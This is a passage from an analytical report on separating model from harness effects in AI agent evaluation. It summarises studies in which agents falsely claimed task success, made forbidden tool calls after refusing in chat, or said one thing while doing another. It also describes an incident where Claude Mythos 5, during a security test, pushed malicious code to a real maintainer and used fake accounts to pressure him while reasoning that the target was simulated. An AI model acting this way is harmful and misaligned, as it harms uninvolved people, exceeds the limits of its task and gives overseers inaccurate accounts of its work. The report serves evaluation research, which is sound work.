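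where μ is the overall average, *a*ₘ is the model's contribution, *b*ₕ is the harness's, *c*ₘₕ is the effect of how well the two fit, and *e* is chance. One run gives only the total, so the modest version is right. But a researcher who runs several models in several harnesses, more than once each, can estimate the separate terms. If *a*ₘ turns out to be large, the model does have a trait of its own, at least across the harnesses in the test.

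What an agent's behaviour shows about its model depends on whether the behaviour concerns ability or conduct. Success is stronger evidence about ability than failure is. An agent that solves a problem shows that its model can do its share of the work, unless the harness supplied the answer. Failure shows much less, as GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores of 62.7% and 99.9% illustrate, and the practical question is then which part to repair. For conduct, such as refusing harmful requests or staying within the limits of a task, good results are weaker evidence than bad ones. An agent that commits one harmful act has proved that it can, but a hundred harmless runs in one harness may be little evidence of how it will behave in another.

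### Failures that follow the harness

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in each of three harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. Each of the six pairs attempted the same 50 command-line tasks once, with nearly the same system prompt and a limit of 15 minutes per task. Pass rates ranged from 38% to 50%, and changing the harness moved a model's score by at most 8 percentage points. Vats and Golev then used a fixed rule to sort the runs by how they ended.

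| Harness and model | Stopped without declaring success | Declared success wrongly | Ran out of time | Ran out of turns | Crashed or failed to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose, Qwen | 20 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Goose, MiniMax | 15 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| OpenCode, Qwen | 15 | 0 | 5 | no limit | 5 |
| OpenCode, MiniMax | 16 | 0 | 10 | no limit | 2 |
| OpenHands-SDK, Qwen | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| OpenHands-SDK, MiniMax | 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

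The clearest pattern is that both models often claimed success wrongly in OpenHands-SDK and never did so in the other two harnesses. Someone who had tested Qwen only in OpenHands-SDK might have concluded that it is overconfident, while someone who had tested it only in Goose might have concluded that it gives up when it should.

Vats and Golev draw the second conclusion about Goose itself, and think users get an honest admission of failure from it. The sorting rule doesn't support that, because it counts a false claim of success only if the agent issued a formal "finish" command. If Goose and OpenCode have no such command, an agent that confidently handed in a wrong answer would count as having stopped without declaring success. The zeros may reflect how each harness ends a run, not how honest its agents are. Vats and Golev also associate OpenCode with running out of time, but it had no limit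 on turns, so long runs could end only that way. With Qwen, it timed out exactly as often as OpenHands-SDK did.

The harnesses differed far more in token use. With both models, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose (1.15 million compared with 28,000 for Qwen). Part of this gap may come from how the tokens were counted. Goose's figure for Qwen is about 750 tokens per turn, which is less than the fixed part of the prompt in mini-SWE-agent, one of the leanest harnesses. A harness that resends its instructions and history at every turn could hardly use so few, so Goose's count may leave out the repeated text. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as one possible cause of the gap but consider the ratio sound.

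### Was it the model or the harness?

The same table suggests that how often an agent runs out of time or turns depends partly on its model. MiniMax ran out more often than Qwen in all three harnesses: 15 times against 4 in Goose, 10 against 5 in OpenCode, and 12 against 11 in OpenHands-SDK. The gap nearly disappears in OpenHands-SDK because Qwen often ran out there too. So the harness also matters, and it affects how much difference the model makes.

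The same method works for other failures. A failure that a model repeats in different harnesses probably comes from the model, and one that every model shows in the same harness probably comes from the harness. A failure that appears only with one combination of model and harness comes from a poor fit between them. For example, Kimi K3 often issued faulty edit commands in OpenHands but avoided them in openJiuwen. Sometimes the model and the harness both contribute. Kimi failed to tell an image editor to quit in two harnesses, so the mistake came from Kimi, but it led to a lost task only in the harness without a time limit.

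Often, the only way to tell whether a behaviour comes from the model or the harness is to run the model in a second harness. When GPT-5 in Codex offered to do more for a user who wasn't there, the habit could have come from its training or from Codex's prompt. Repeated runs also matter, because a single odd failure may just be the chance variation that Liu and Han measured.

### Refusals in chat and with tools

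Developers have mostly trained and tested models to refuse harmful requests in text. Several studies from 2026 tested whether these refusals carry over when a model acts as an agent, by giving the same model the same request in both settings.

For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a version for chat, one for a model with tools, and one with tools and added pressure to comply. The harness was minimal, with five tools per subject and no memory or planning. The researchers used twenty fixed rules, rather than another model, to judge whether a tool call was harmful. The rules checked for such things as a missing authorisation or a request for protected patient data.

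Their main measure counts how many of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat led to a forbidden tool call in the version with tools. Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. Given tools, it made a forbidden call for about 150 of those 289, or 52%. The last three columns of the table break the result down by system prompt.

| Model | Refused in chat | Forbidden call after a refusal in chat | Neutral prompt | Prompt with safety reminders | Prompt that encourages tool use |
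|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% | 18% |

Qwen and Llama refused equally often in chat, so a chat test would have ranked them as equals, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to make the forbidden call afterwards. Command R did little harm mainly because it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests. Every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low figure isn't reassuring. The system prompt greatly changed the results for most models. Safety reminders nearly closed the gap for Gemma but left most of it for Qwen.

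These are open models, several of them small and old, and current leading models may do better. The versions with tools also named the tool to use, and this difference in wording may account for some of the gap. But Gupta and colleagues also found a change inside the models. They located a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests in chat. When tools were available, the pattern was weaker in four of the five models, and in all five, unsafe calls were more common when the pattern was weaker. When the researchers restored it to its level in chat, this prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then called no tool. The tools in the prompt had evidently changed how the same weights processed a request, though this pattern doesn't explain the whole effect.

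A model can refuse a request in its text while carrying it out through tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found cases of this in every model they tested. Safety instructions in the prompt made it rarer but didn't eliminate it. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reproduced the result with open models, which refused in text after already making the tool call. A tester who reads only the final message would record these runs as refusals.

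The same paper tested a remedy, training each model on 80 harmful requests paired with plain-text refusals and 80 harmless examples. In some models the refusals carried over to tool calls. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls, but also fewer of the harmless calls it should have made.

### One set of questions in four settings

Other safety scores change little when a model runs in a harness. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The models answered directly and in three harnesses, giving 60,112 scored answers. Gringras preregistered the plan, which counted two settings as equivalent if their scores were within 2 points of each other.

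ReAct and a multi-agent harness each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, which was within the margin. A map-reduce harness, which splits a question into parts, gives them to separate workers and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer in 14. Much of that decline occurred because the harness usually left out the answer options when it split the multiple-choice questions, so the workers treated them as open questions. Even without a harness, changing the question format alone moved scores up or down by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks. Scoring also differed between the formats, so these shifts may be weak evidence about the models themselves.

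The averages hide large differences between models. On the same questions about sycophancy, the map-reduce harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A company that relied on the average, or on a test of the other model, would have been wrong about the direction of the change. (Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build much of the testing software, and asks for an independent replication for that reason.)

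The small average effects don't conflict with the large gaps in *Behavior Beyond Text*, because Gringras's agents answered questions and Gupta and colleagues' agents could act. Experiments with bodies had similar results to those with tools. The Claude models that nearly always behaved well in written scenarios did worse when they controlled a simulated robot. Gringras also cites a study of 750 tasks for embodied agents in which the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model did.

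### What Claude Mythos 5 did and what it called harmful

The most closely studied case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it gave several models a security exercise that required them to retrieve a piece of data from a small network. UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times, and in 10 runs an agent acted without permission against real people or organisations on the internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and UK AISI has found no evidence of harm.

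The surroundings clearly contributed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, making it very difficult or impossible to succeed within the rules.

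In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used compaction, a part of the harness, to test what the model contributed. They compacted the history of the worst run into a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code. The summary described real people as "personas", so they first removed such wording, then added up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. From each version, they either let the model continue with simulated tools or stopped and asked it about the situation.

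As the facts accumulated, Mythos 5's answers changed but its actions did not. With about four of the facts, it said more often than not that an attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the prompt also included a section telling it not to attack, it held back in 22 of 25 runs but still went ahead in the other 3.

Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, also frequently attacked in cases where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 and two other Claude models still showed clear gaps, while the rest showed little or none.

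A model's answer to a question is therefore poor evidence of what it will do in the middle of a long task. The two settings differ much as chat and tool use do. A model answering a question only has to make a judgement, while a model in the middle of a task has an unfinished job and a history of failed attempts. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's safety training carried over less well to the long task, but they had no access to the details of that training.

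They also think that Mythos 5 reasoned towards the conclusion that let it continue. It often argued that the maintainer was part of the exercise, citing things that would be equally true of a real person, such as his use of AI coding tools. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all of them supported the view that the target was simulated, whereas carelessness alone should have produced some errors in the other direction.

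Anthropic's replays suggest that timing matters. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early in the run. When Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to outsiders into the model's earlier reasoning, the rate fell to 13%. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic calls this a kind of momentum. Momentum would help explain why 16 added facts made no difference in UK AISI's experiment, which started late in the run. However, Anthropic's early edit changed the model's own reasoning, while UK AISI's changed a summary, so the form of the information may matter as well as its timing.

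### Is context an excuse?

If an agent's surroundings shape its conduct this much, its developer can always blame them when it misbehaves. In July, Anthropic disclosed other cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. The news site Forkast reports that the company described them as closer to a harness and operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not reliably do what people intend. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. This partly supports the company's description, because a model that attacks a real system after being told it is simulated has done something different from one that knows its target is real.

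But the excuse has limits, and testing different models in the same set of surroundings helps to find them. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises with the same testing software. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. For runs where it didn't try, the table also shows the main reason found in its written reasoning.

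| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
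| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The models faced the same scenarios and used the same software, so their surroundings can't explain why one attacked in 60% of runs and another in none. Mythos 5 also attacked in many different scenarios, so the July run was not a fluke caused by one faulty instruction. This is good evidence about the model, though only about how it behaves in security exercises.

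Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but Opus 5.5 generally reasoned that an attack was wrong, while GPT-5.5 generally reasoned that it wouldn't work. Better tools or an easier target might therefore change GPT-5.5's behaviour without any change to its weights. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low purely because of the harness. The tests ran without compaction, and in 153 of 200 runs the model filled its context window before the exercise ended.

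The context of a test can explain a model's good behaviour as well as its bad behaviour. The newer Claude models more often suspected that the exercise was a test of their conduct, while Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may therefore behave better in general, or only when they think they are being tested. GPT-6 Astra presents the reverse problem, because it correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have held back if the targets had been real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting harmful conduct as important evidence when a model believes it is in a simulation, because models also form this belief wrongly. OpenAI found signs of this belief in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real.

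It makes no difference to a maintainer under pressure from fake accounts whether the model or the harness was at fault. A company that deploys an agent has chosen both, so it is responsible for what they do together. Finding a cause in one doesn't clear the other. UK AISI accepts in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, and Anthropic called the incident a serious failure of alignment. Both have something to fix, and a fix by one wouldn't excuse the other from making its own.

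### How to test an agent and report the result

A score for "Claude" or "GPT" is incomplete unless it names the harness. Vats and Golev propose that leaderboards rank model-harness pairs and list token use, waiting time and types of failure alongside the pass rate. A usable description of the agent would also give the harness's version, system prompt, tools, memory settings, and limits on time and turns, as well as the model's reasoning effort and which safeguards were on. For a robot, it should specify whether the model set motor torques or gave instructions to a trained walking policy.

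The right harness depends on what the score is for, and reports often leave this out.

| Purpose of the test | Suitable harness | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Compare models | The same one for every model, and preferably several | Each model's score in each harness |
| Find the most a system can do | The best one available for each model, with generous limits | How many harnesses the testers tried, and the cost |
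| Predict a deployment | The one that users will get, with the same tools, access and safeguards | Results for that version only |
| Explain a failure | At least two, each with at least two models | Types of failure for each pair |

Mixing these purposes causes much of the confusion. A common harness is fair in that every model gets the same software, but that software may suit one model better than another, so a ranking that holds in several harnesses deserves more trust. Searching for the most a system can do is a good way to assess how dangerous it is, since an attacker will also look for the best harness. It is a poor way to compare systems if one company's engineers spent a month on the harness and another's spent a day.

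To assess an agent's conduct, testers need to check every tool call as well as the closing message. They also need to test the configuration that people will use. Gringras found that results were too inconsistent between benchmarks and settings to justify basing a model's release on a single overall safety score.

Rare behaviour takes many runs to find. If an agent misbehaves with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Opus 5.5 did not misbehave in 300 runs, which would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1% if the runs were independent. The limit is somewhat higher because those runs repeated 100 scenarios three times each.

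It is hard to give agents the same access in a test as in a real deployment without putting people at risk. The July exercise gave its agents access to the real internet, and real people became targets. UK AISI has since committed to keep such tests offline until it has stronger controls, according to Bot Mutiny. Simulations avoid this risk, but models increasingly notice them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company, and measured whether they sabotaged the research and whether they could tell the test from real use. UK AISI has also built testing software that imitates a company's internal coding agent, to make tests harder to distinguish from real use.

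Testers can also measure how a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic published that share but gave little or no estimate of how much better or worse the awareness made the model behave. Without one, readers can't tell how far the audit results apply to ordinary use.
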